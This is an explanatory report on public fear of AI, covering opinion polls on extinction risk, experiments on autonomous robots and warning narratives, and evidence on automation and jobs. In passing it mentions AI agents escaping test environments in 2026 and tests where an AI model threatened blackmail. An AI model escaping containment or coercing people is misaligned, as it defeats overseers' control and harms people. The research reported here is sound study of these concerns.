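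An older survey, the 2019 study "Scary Robots", asked 1,078 people in the UK about the hopes and fears that recur in stories about AI. It found that 51% were concerned about obsolescence, or redundancy, and 45% about an uprising. The researchers admitted that two of their definitions overlapped, and a six-point difference would be unreliable even without that problem. Still, nearly half of those surveyed were concerned about an uprising more than three years before ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI familiar to most people.

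After several years of asking, YouGov (2023) found that the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival had jumped by ten points. By then, ChatGPT had attracted wide public interest, and senior figures in the field had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Because the two came so close together, the survey cannot show whether the technology or the warning frightened people more.

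### Whether the summer of 2026 changed minds

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and September 2026 whether, in people's day-to-day lives, "AI will do more good than harm or do more harm than good". In March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%. The answers barely changed over six months that included the agents' escapes and a public resignation.

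Reuters and Ipsos did find a small rise in September, when 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). That was up from 36% in August and the highest since the question began in March. But changes this small are hard to tell from chance. If two polls each have a margin of error of 2.9 points, as AP-NORC's did, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.1 points (2.9 multiplied by the square root of two). Quinnipiac's two-point fall and a three-point rise would both be within that margin.

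Comparisons between different pollsters are even less reliable. Pew found in February that 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. Joining these figures on a graph would give the misleading impression that worry rose in the spring and fell after the incidents. YouGov's own figure seems to have dropped within weeks. In its poll of 29 May to 1 June, which used a similar question, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said "too quickly", so the overall figure must have been below 71%. The samples also differ, since YouGov polls people who have signed up to take surveys, while AP-NORC uses a randomly selected panel.

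The incidents may have made people more afraid even though Quinnipiac's result stayed flat. The question is about day-to-day life, which for most people doesn't change when an AI agent breaks out of a test environment. Someone could be far more afraid of autonomous agents than in March and still give the same answer, because it depends mainly on how AI affects their job, their children's homework and their phone calls to the bank. The survival question would be a better measure, but a single result of 73% cannot show a change.

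An overall figure can also stay steady while groups move sharply in opposite directions. Rutgers University found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, ending at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Fear of extinction has also split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, at 42% and 45%. By 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives.

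That divide has not made the fear partisan so far. The Express Tribune reports that 60% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, even though Trump has dismissed such warnings, as did 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. In the AP-NORC poll, more Democrats than Republicans said that AI was developing too fast (76% and 54%), but similar shares of both wanted the government to make human control a priority.

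Even a large rise would have been hard to attribute to the incidents. Politico's poll began five days after Coxon's resignation, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development and a national election was approaching. To isolate the incidents' effect, researchers would need a survey experiment in which some people read about the escaped agents and others read about something else. But that would measure the effect of reading a short account, while people who followed the news that summer saw months of coverage.

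### What AI researchers have answered

Experts in surveys usually estimate a probability, so their answers are hard to compare with polls on whether people are concerned. The largest expert survey, conducted in late 2023 before most of the recent progress in AI, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome specifically because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

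The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The wording apparently influenced the researchers' answers, as it may have influenced YouGov's respondents, who worried more about AI than about "a technology." People who know how AI models work can still be influenced by wording, and the probabilities they give are still not measurements. Individual warnings are even harder to interpret. SmarterArticles describes a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. That is one person's estimate, and it made news partly because it was so high.

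Experts' answers may also be closer to the public's than they look. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac they are "very concerned", tell YouGov that AI is not likely to destroy humanity, and leave AI off a list of the three most likely causes of extinction. Depending on the poll, someone with this opinion would be among the 73% who are concerned about human survival or the 84% who did not pick AI.

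## What makes people afraid of autonomous machines

Polls measure how many people are afraid of AI but rarely what made them afraid. Researchers can look for what frightened people have in common, but an experiment is a better way to find the cause.

### Who is afraid

Much of the early evidence comes from a single wave of the Chapman Survey of American Fears, which asked 1,541 people about crime, disasters, technology, unemployment and their own mental health. In *“You’re Fired,” Says the Robot*, the sociologist Paul McClure used their answers to study "technophobes", people who said they were afraid or very afraid of things like robots in the workforce, robots that make decisions, AI, and technology they did not understand. According to Baylor University's *People afraid of robots much more likely to fear losing their jobs* (2017), 37% of respondents were technophobes. Women, people who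 were not white and people with less education reported the most fear.

Another analysis of the same survey grouped people by similar patterns of answers and placed about 26% in a group with heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. Both analyses used the same 1,541 people, so the eleven-point gap comes from how the researchers defined fear.

McClure's technophobes were three times as likely as other people to fear unemployment, and nearly three times as likely to fear not having enough money in future. Some people may fear robots because they fear for their jobs, such as a lorry driver whose firm has ordered self-driving lorries. The influence could also run the other way, which is the possibility McClure set out to explore. Someone who already finds robots unnerving may be quicker to see them as rivals for work.

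Both fears could also have a common cause. A person with little education and an insecure job has reason to worry about money and about new technology, even if neither worry adds to the other. An anxious temperament could also cause both. Technophobes had 95% greater odds than others of being unable to stop or control their worrying, and 76% greater odds of feeling as if something awful might happen. McClure denies that technophobes are just generally fearful people, and they did fear automation more than public speaking or romantic rejection. But an anxious person can fear some things more than others, so temperament may still explain part of the link.

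Fear of robots in the workforce counts towards being classed as a technophobe, and it is already close to a fear of losing work, so some of the correlation comes from the definition. To find out whether one fear causes the other, researchers would have to change one and see whether the other changes too.

### Robots that can disobey

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to one group as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to the other as able only to follow commands. The first group rated robots in general as more threatening, had a more negative attitude to them and were more opposed to robotics research. This is much better evidence of a cause than McClure's, because the researchers controlled what each group saw, whereas McClure could only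 observe who was already afraid.

The study measured "realistic" threats, which are threats to jobs, resources and safety, and "identity" threats, which are threats to the sense that humans are distinct and special. People felt both more strongly when the robots seemed autonomous. Both also helped to account statistically for the more negative attitudes, and realistic threats often accounted for more. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers varied the robots' autonomy, not the feeling of threat. People may have rated the robots as more threatening because they already disliked them.

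In the experiment, the idea that robots might ignore orders raised scores on a measure that covered both jobs and safety. This suggests that fear of losing control can spread to fear for jobs, though concern about safety may explain most of the rise. A robot that ignores orders is not obviously a stronger competitor for work, since employers would presumably prefer one that obeys. If people did worry more about jobs, they may have been reacting to how capable the autonomous robots seemed.

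"Autonomy" is ambiguous in this research. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* points out that people may hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot because they would have less control over it, or because its intelligence seems threatening. A robot that can disregard commands could cause both reactions.

An Austrian experiment from February 2020 tested whether people's attitudes to a robot depend on who is in control. Participants watched a video of a worker and a robot assembling a mixer in a factory, and imagined themselves as the worker. In one version, the worker made the decisions and the robot waited for commands. In the other, the robot decided the order of the steps and told the worker what to do, and the worker could only veto its decisions. People rated the second robot about half a point worse on an eight-point scale covering qualities such as friendliness,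 usefulness and safety. But three standard measures of negative attitudes to robots, including one about whether robots will dominate society, showed no significant difference between the two versions.

The more independent robot was associated with negative attitudes when people felt they had little control over the work. This fits the idea that people mind a machine's independence less if they believe they can step in. But the evidence is thin. The final sample was only 92 people, recruited through personal contacts. The researchers had excluded nine others who did not see the robot as having the intended level of autonomy, which probably made the video look more effective than it would be with the public.

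Threats to identity are harder to picture than threats to jobs. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues compared reactions to an android, which closely resembles a person, and a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but is plainly a machine. Participants found the android more threatening than the humanoid robot when they were told that the robots could outperform people on physical and mental tasks. Without that information, their reactions to the two robots did not differ significantly. People seemed to react to the combination of a close human resemblance and superior ability.

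People may also respond to such a machine by changing their idea of what makes us human. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues ran three experiments with 920 people. When robots seemed more able to act on their own, participants considered that ability less important to being human.

Machines that appear to plan, remember or have feelings often strike people as eerie, a reaction Grundke (2024) discusses as the "uncanny valley of mind". But people can find a machine eerie without expecting it to take power, just as many find waxworks eerie without thinking they are dangerous.

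### Machines that don't suit the job

People may also fear AI because they think it lacks qualities that a job requires. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that tested this idea with 500 people in each of 20 countries. Participants first rated to what extent a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should have each of eight qualities: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. They then rated how much of each quality AI could have at its full potential. Finally, they rated their fear of AI in each job from 0 to 100.

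For every person and job, the researchers counted how many of the eight qualities the person thought AI could match. If someone thought a judge needs 90 points of fairness and AI could reach only 60, fairness did not count as a match. Each additional match went with about one point less fear. Going from no matches to eight would therefore correspond to a drop of only about eight points, which is less than the gap between the most and least fearful countries. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China.

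The number of matches explained only 0.4% of the variation between individual answers, but 40% of the variation between the average answers for each job in each country. Averaging the answers of 500 people cancels out many personal differences, such as a habit of choosing high numbers, and makes a weak pattern much easier to see. The theory is therefore fairly good at predicting which jobs will make people in a country uneasy, but nearly useless for predicting whether a particular person is afraid.

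People's ratings of AI's potential, considered alone, barely predicted how afraid they were. If people feared AI mainly because it might become too capable, those who rated its potential highest should have been the most afraid, but they were not. However, the ratings covered warmth and fairness as well as intelligence, so they do not specifically measure a belief that machines could become dangerously intelligent.

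Judges were the exception to the theory, because people usually feared AI judges much more than it predicted. In every country, people feared an AI judge the most or second-most of the six jobs. Dong and colleagues conclude that another factor is involved. One possibility is power. Unlike a journalist, a judge can send people to prison, and people might object to a machine having that authority even if they thought it would be fair.

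The study was a survey, so it cannot show that a mismatch causes fear. A person who already dislikes the idea of an AI doctor may rate AI as insincere because of that dislike. Dong and colleagues also did not measure worry about job losses, so they could not say whether a mismatch matters after accounting for that worry. The pattern did not appear in China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries. The researchers advise against reading much into this, since a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance.

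### Human-like language

Many critics blame fear of AI partly on anthropomorphism, describing or treating a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or motives. If a newspaper reports that a model "decided" to do something, readers may picture a mind with plans of its own. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes what people believe.

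Researchers edited real articles about language models and about systems that recommend films or products, making two versions of each. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Between January and May 2026, 718 people in the United States read seven or eight pages in one of the two versions and passed a comprehension test. They answered questions about AI before and after reading.

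Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human-like terms made almost no difference. By their Bayes factors, the results on loss of control were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one, and the results on AI replacing human workers were about nine times as likely. However, participants had probably seen such descriptions for years, so one more article may have added little. The study also could not rule out small effects that build up over time.

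Another 97 people read articles warning about AI. The articles covered catastrophic risks, computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to speak about the dangers, and tests in which an AI model threatened someone with blackmail. Afterwards, the readers' average view of AI's effect on society was 0.40 points worse on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. Both scores rose slightly in the groups that read the neutral articles, so the declines probably came from the warnings and not from answering the questions twice.

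The warnings did not clearly change beliefs about lost work. Participants answered six questions about whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers, experts and human company, and whether they would want it to. They chose the answer that favoured AI about 20% of the time both before and after reading the warnings. The share who thought AI would put human experts out of a job, which one question asked about directly, rose by about nine percentage points, just short of the study's threshold for evidence of a change. The questions were also about other people's work, so participants could have become more worried about their own jobs without changing their answers.

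The result for loss of control was inconclusive, partly because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. Participants first said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and afterwards with stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect, but by only 0.14 points among people who had read the warnings, compared with between 0.29 and 0.75 points among those who had read neutral articles. This suggests that the warnings made people more worried about losing control, though Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison.

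People who had read the warnings also described a conversation with a chatbot in more human terms. This suggests that frightening stories may lead people to use such language, whereas critics usually suppose that the language makes people afraid.

### An evening at Harvard

Arguments about danger can also sway people who already take it seriously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

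About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from wide bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and more than half chose the same band both times.

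| How much people had heard about the topic | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. The result for experts depends on only two people who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and the discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

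The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Others may have reconsidered simply because they were asked again. An equally confident speaker on the other side might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. The audience was also unusual, as its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

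### Whether fear of takeover distracts from other harms

Warnings about AI takeover might make people more afraid of AI and also draw attention away from harms that are already happening. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had raised a similar concern. One said that vivid thought experiments about advanced AI are easy to talk about, but that this does not make them the greatest risk.

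In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three experiments in 2024 to test whether these narratives draw attention away from immediate harms. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third 4,800 in the United States. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

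The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance.

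The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, because more tests produce more chance results. The larger third experiment found no such fall. Chance is the simpler explanation for the mismatch, but the headlines might also affect the British and American publics differently, since half of the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American.

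These experiments also bear on McClure's correlation, because job losses were among the immediate harms that worried participants most. If fear of takeover generally made people fear for their jobs, frightening headlines should have reliably raised concern about immediate harms, and they did not. This weakens one explanation of why the same people hold both fears. It leaves open the more familiar explanation, that people who fear for their jobs come to fear robots in general. To test that, researchers would have to give people news of layoffs and then ask them about takeover.

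*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes Hoes and Gilardi's result to mean that the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present problems. That caution is sensible because participants rated each risk separately and, as with the opinion polls, might have answered differently if they had been asked to choose between risks.

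Parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so critics can accept that individuals worry about several things at once and still argue that institutions neglect some of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle how institutions set their agendas or distribute money, expertise and regulators' attention.

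Critics who say that takeover stories distract institutions would have to show that the stories caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one version of the argument, in which talk of existential risk creates hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk brought in money, the money would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms. The paper acknowledges that technology executives can distract from current harms when they resist regulation and call for self-regulation instead. According to the paper, they probably do not need to invoke existential risk to do so. It cites OpenAI's agreements restricting what people could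 disclose, which it interprets as an attempt to limit discussion of every kind of harm.

Campaigners who want stricter rules on AI doubt that takeover stories lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to see how the story relates to their own lives. It argues that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. Several of the researchers work for campaign and policy groups, so they have a stake in which messages succeed. They also focus on what makes people act, and a message that fails to do that could still make many people afraid.

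## Losing work to machines: what workers expect and what has happened

Most workers expect AI to eliminate jobs, but far fewer expect to lose their own. When pollsters ask people separately about their own job, household, industry and country, worry tends to increase in that order.

### Whose job

Gallup has asked employed Americans several times since 2023 how likely it is that new technology, automation or AI will eliminate their job within five years. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that about 3% to 4% called this very likely in most rounds. In early 2026, about 19% called it very or somewhat likely.

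More people worry about losing their job than expect to lose it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. The figure was 13% to 17% between 2017 and 2021 and 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, so the rise has not been steady. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that 38% of workers were worried about AI replacing their own job and 55% were not.

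The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that just over 10% of respondents in December 2025 were worried about losing their job to AI, about twice the share a year earlier. But 60% of the same respondents expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce to their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, only 3% were worried about their own job, but 65% expected cuts in their industry.

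Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of 4,531 adults polled in June feared AI could put them or someone they lived with out of work. Surveys have also asked about jobs across the economy. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found that 54% of British workers expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. In the United States, Reuters (2025) found that 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently.

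| Whose work | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Own job | Very likely to disappear within five years (Makridis, US) | 3–4% |
| Own job | Worried about losing it to AI (Boston Fed, US) | 10% |
| Own job | Worried that technology could make it obsolete (Saad, US) | 27% |
| Own job | Worried about AI replacing it (King's College London, UK) | 38% |
| Household | Fear that AI could put a member out of work (Reuters, US) | 53% |
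| Own industry | Expect layoffs or fewer workers (Boston Fed, US) | 60% |
| Whole economy | Expect widespread unemployment (King's College London, UK) | 54% |
| Whole economy | Concerned about permanent job losses (Reuters, US) | 71% |

A survey by the payroll company ADP seems to show much more fear, though not necessarily of AI. *Job insecurity* (Hayes and Northup, 2026) reports that only 22% of workers strongly agreed that their job was safe from elimination. The other 78% include people who agreed, but not strongly, so not all of them are afraid. *Workers around the world are scared* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which gives the sample as more than 39,000 workers in 36 countries, blames AI for their anxiety. But jobs disappear for many reasons, and the 22% had hardly changed since 2024, even though AI was spreading. Knowledge workers, whose tasks today's AI models can often do, also felt safer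 (30%) than people doing repetitive tasks (16%).

### Why people exempt themselves

Arithmetic explains part of the gap between the personal and general figures. If an industry loses a tenth of its jobs, everyone in it can correctly expect cuts, even though nine in ten will keep their jobs. Employers can also shrink a workforce without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. In that case the remaining workers are right to feel safe, and the loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired.

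Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) found that 36% of employed Americans never used AI at work and another 23% rarely did. In Gallup's surveys, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear for their jobs as people who used it a few times a month or year.

Workers' fear of losing their jobs also varied with how they judged AI's effect on their productivity. The Boston Fed's researchers estimated that about 6% of workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive were worried about losing their job, as were about 6% of those who strongly disagreed. Among those who neither agreed nor disagreed, 21% were worried. Many in this middle group had probably handed some of their tasks to AI without getting much more done, which would give them reason to wonder whether their employer still needed them.

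Some people probably also think of themselves as exceptions. King's College London found that 60% of the public thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own. Both groups could be right, for the same arithmetical reason as before, but people are biased judges of their own minds and usefulness.

### How automation removes work and creates it

Whether the general fear is justified depends on what happens after a machine takes over a task. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out a widely used model in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model treats production as a list of tasks, and a firm gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

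1. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. This is the displacement effect.
2. The firm's costs fall, so it can charge less and sell more, or its customers have more money to spend elsewhere. Either way, demand grows for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect.
3. New tasks appear that people do better than machines, which brings labour back. This is the reinstatement effect.

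Suppose a parcel firm employs 100 people to handle 10,000 parcels a day, 40 of them sorting and 60 delivering. Each costs $200 a day, so a parcel costs the firm $2.00 in wages, of which sorting accounts for 80 cents. The firm then buys a machine that does all the sorting for 30 cents a parcel, and cuts its price from $2.00 to $1.50. If n is the number of people doing new tasks, the firm now employs:

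60 × (parcels per day ÷ 10,000) + n

If the lower price raises sales by 20%, to 12,000 parcels, the firm needs 72 drivers, and employment falls by 28. If sales rise by 80%, to 18,000 parcels, it needs 108 drivers, and employment rises by eight. The same machine can therefore reduce or increase employment, depending on how strongly customers respond to the price. New tasks can also add jobs. With 12,000 parcels, the firm would employ 102 people if it also needed 10 technicians for the machine and 20 people for a new returns service.

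A machine that barely saves money is the worst kind for workers. If sorting by machine cost 78 cents a parcel, the price would hardly fall and sales would hardly grow, but the 40 sorters would still lose their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies".

Even when the firm employs fewer people, the money it saves on wages can support jobs elsewhere. In the first case, its daily wage bill falls by $5,600. The machine's supplier receives $3,600 of that, and customers, who now pay $18,000 in total instead of $20,000, keep the other $2,000. If all this money eventually paid people at the same wage, it would support 28 jobs, as many as the firm cut. The 28 sorters might not be able to get those jobs, which could be in another city or need other skills. But jobs created this way are the main reason two centuries of automation have not left most people without work.

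New tasks may not appear fast enough to replace those that machines take over. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the displacement of workers by automation and their reinstatement through new tasks roughly balanced in the United States in the four decades after 1947. After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed.

New tasks have usually gone to people because most machines do only one job, while people can learn new ones. For AI to change that, it would have to learn new tasks about as soon as they appeared and do them for less than any wage people would accept. It would need robots for physical tasks, and customers would have to stop preferring a human nurse or waiter. Chips and electricity would also have to be plentiful. If they were scarce, owners would use AI where it was most profitable and leave the other work to people. The fear of losing one's income could then come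 true even if everyone still had a job, because wages might be too low to live on.

In the King's College London survey, 58% of British workers thought companies would spend what they saved through AI on more AI instead of on hiring people for new roles, and 51% of employers agreed. American workers were more hopeful in some of the industries where fear of job loss was highest. The Boston Fed found that 54% of workers in business services and 55% in leisure services expected AI to create new positions.

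### What industrial robots did

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the pessimistic side of their model in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), using data on industrial robots in the United States from 1990 to 2007. Robots spread much faster in some industries, such as car making, so areas with more of those industries were more exposed. The economists compared employment and wages between more and less exposed areas. To avoid confusing the effect of robots with local troubles, they predicted each area's exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe.

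They found that one more robot for every thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about three jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because the economists had to use a model to account for benefits, such as cheaper cars, that reach the whole country and don't show up in a comparison between areas. Still, the study shows that displacement can outweigh the other two effects for many years. It covers machines that weld, paint and lift, so we can't tell from it what software that writes and plans will do.

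### Young workers and AI

About 3% of American workers say they have already lost a job because of AI, according to a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers in the summer of 2026. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the survey, which is described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). In a workforce of roughly 160 million, 3% would be nearly five million people. About 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% attributed a promotion to AI.

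But workers often have to guess why they lost a job. Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey, told Reuters she suspected AI had played a role in why she lost hers. The survey also misses young people who were never hired, since they had no job to lose.

Payroll records avoid both problems. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the study found no sign of job losses across the economy.

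Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

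Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI caused this but do not claim that it did. Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, sets out their reasons. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The education result may point to another cause, or it may show how AI widens the gap, since formal education mostly teaches the kind of written-down knowledge that AI reproduces best.

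Earlier recessions give reason to doubt that generative AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in government data. They found that by the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to older workers and to other industries. The same calculation gives falls of 15% to 18% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. Employers may stop hiring beginners for such jobs whenever they become cautious.

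AI remains a suspected cause because this fall differs from the earlier ones in two ways. The earlier falls followed recessions, and Meng and Chen found that a fall this large is unusual outside a downturn. Older workers also lost exposed jobs in the earlier episodes, but this time their numbers held up. However, the government's monthly household survey showed a somewhat smaller fall of about 12%, or about 2% when calculated another way.

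*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no effect on unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. This is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

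Studies of firms that use AI also have conflicting results. Meng and Chen cite American research that found slower hiring of juniors at firms that adopted AI, and Danish research that found no such decline. They also cite a study that found that firms using Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations, but that fewer contracts are ending too. It also reports that heavy users of AI employ about as many people as other firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites one study that found rising employment in exposed sectors.

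AI had not caused mass unemployment by the autumn of 2026. Young people hoping to enter an occupation exposed to AI have more reason to worry than workers already in one. The Pew Research Center found that 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. In Britain, 22% of employers surveyed by King's College London said they had already cut roles or reduced hiring because of AI, though employers may find it easier to blame AI than to admit to weak sales.

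### Humanoid and warehouse robots

Robots that look like people are still rare at work. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites estimates by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data, leaving roughly 7,500 worldwide for real work.

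Humanoid robots now at work mostly do one task in one controlled area. At a warehouse in Georgia, a robot called Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates, which Sellers calls a small volume for a large distribution centre. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, humanoids loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months before their maker retired them. Tesla began building its Optimus robot on a production line in the last quarter of 2026 and expects to start selling it to other companies around the end of 2027.

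The price of the machine is no longer the main obstacle to using humanoid robots. The average humanoid shipped in early 2026 brought in about $29,600, less than many American warehouse workers earn in a year. But Digit's maker charges about $500,000 for a trial, and it reports roughly 98% accuracy at another customer's sites. If that means 2% of crates go wrong, somebody has to deal with about 500 of the 25,000 that Digit moved there. The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in regular production in factories or supply chains by 2028. IDC is more optimistic and expects annual shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030.

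For now, warehouse workers are more likely to encounter wheeled robots than humanoids, and Gartner expects such purpose-built machines to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) describes an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots do repetitive work and some employees have moved into technical roles. Those new roles are a small example of the reinstatement effect, but one warehouse cannot show whether Amazon will need fewer people overall. Mohammed Khan, a senior manager there, said he could not predict whether robots would eventually replace the warehouse's jobs, including his own.

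### What the fear does at work

Fear of replacement can harm workers who never lose their jobs. Makridis used repeated Gallup surveys of the same people to compare each worker with themselves at different times. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, their burnout was 0.18 standard deviations higher and their engagement with work was 0.20 lower. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. These effects are modest. The drop in engagement would move an average worker from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile.

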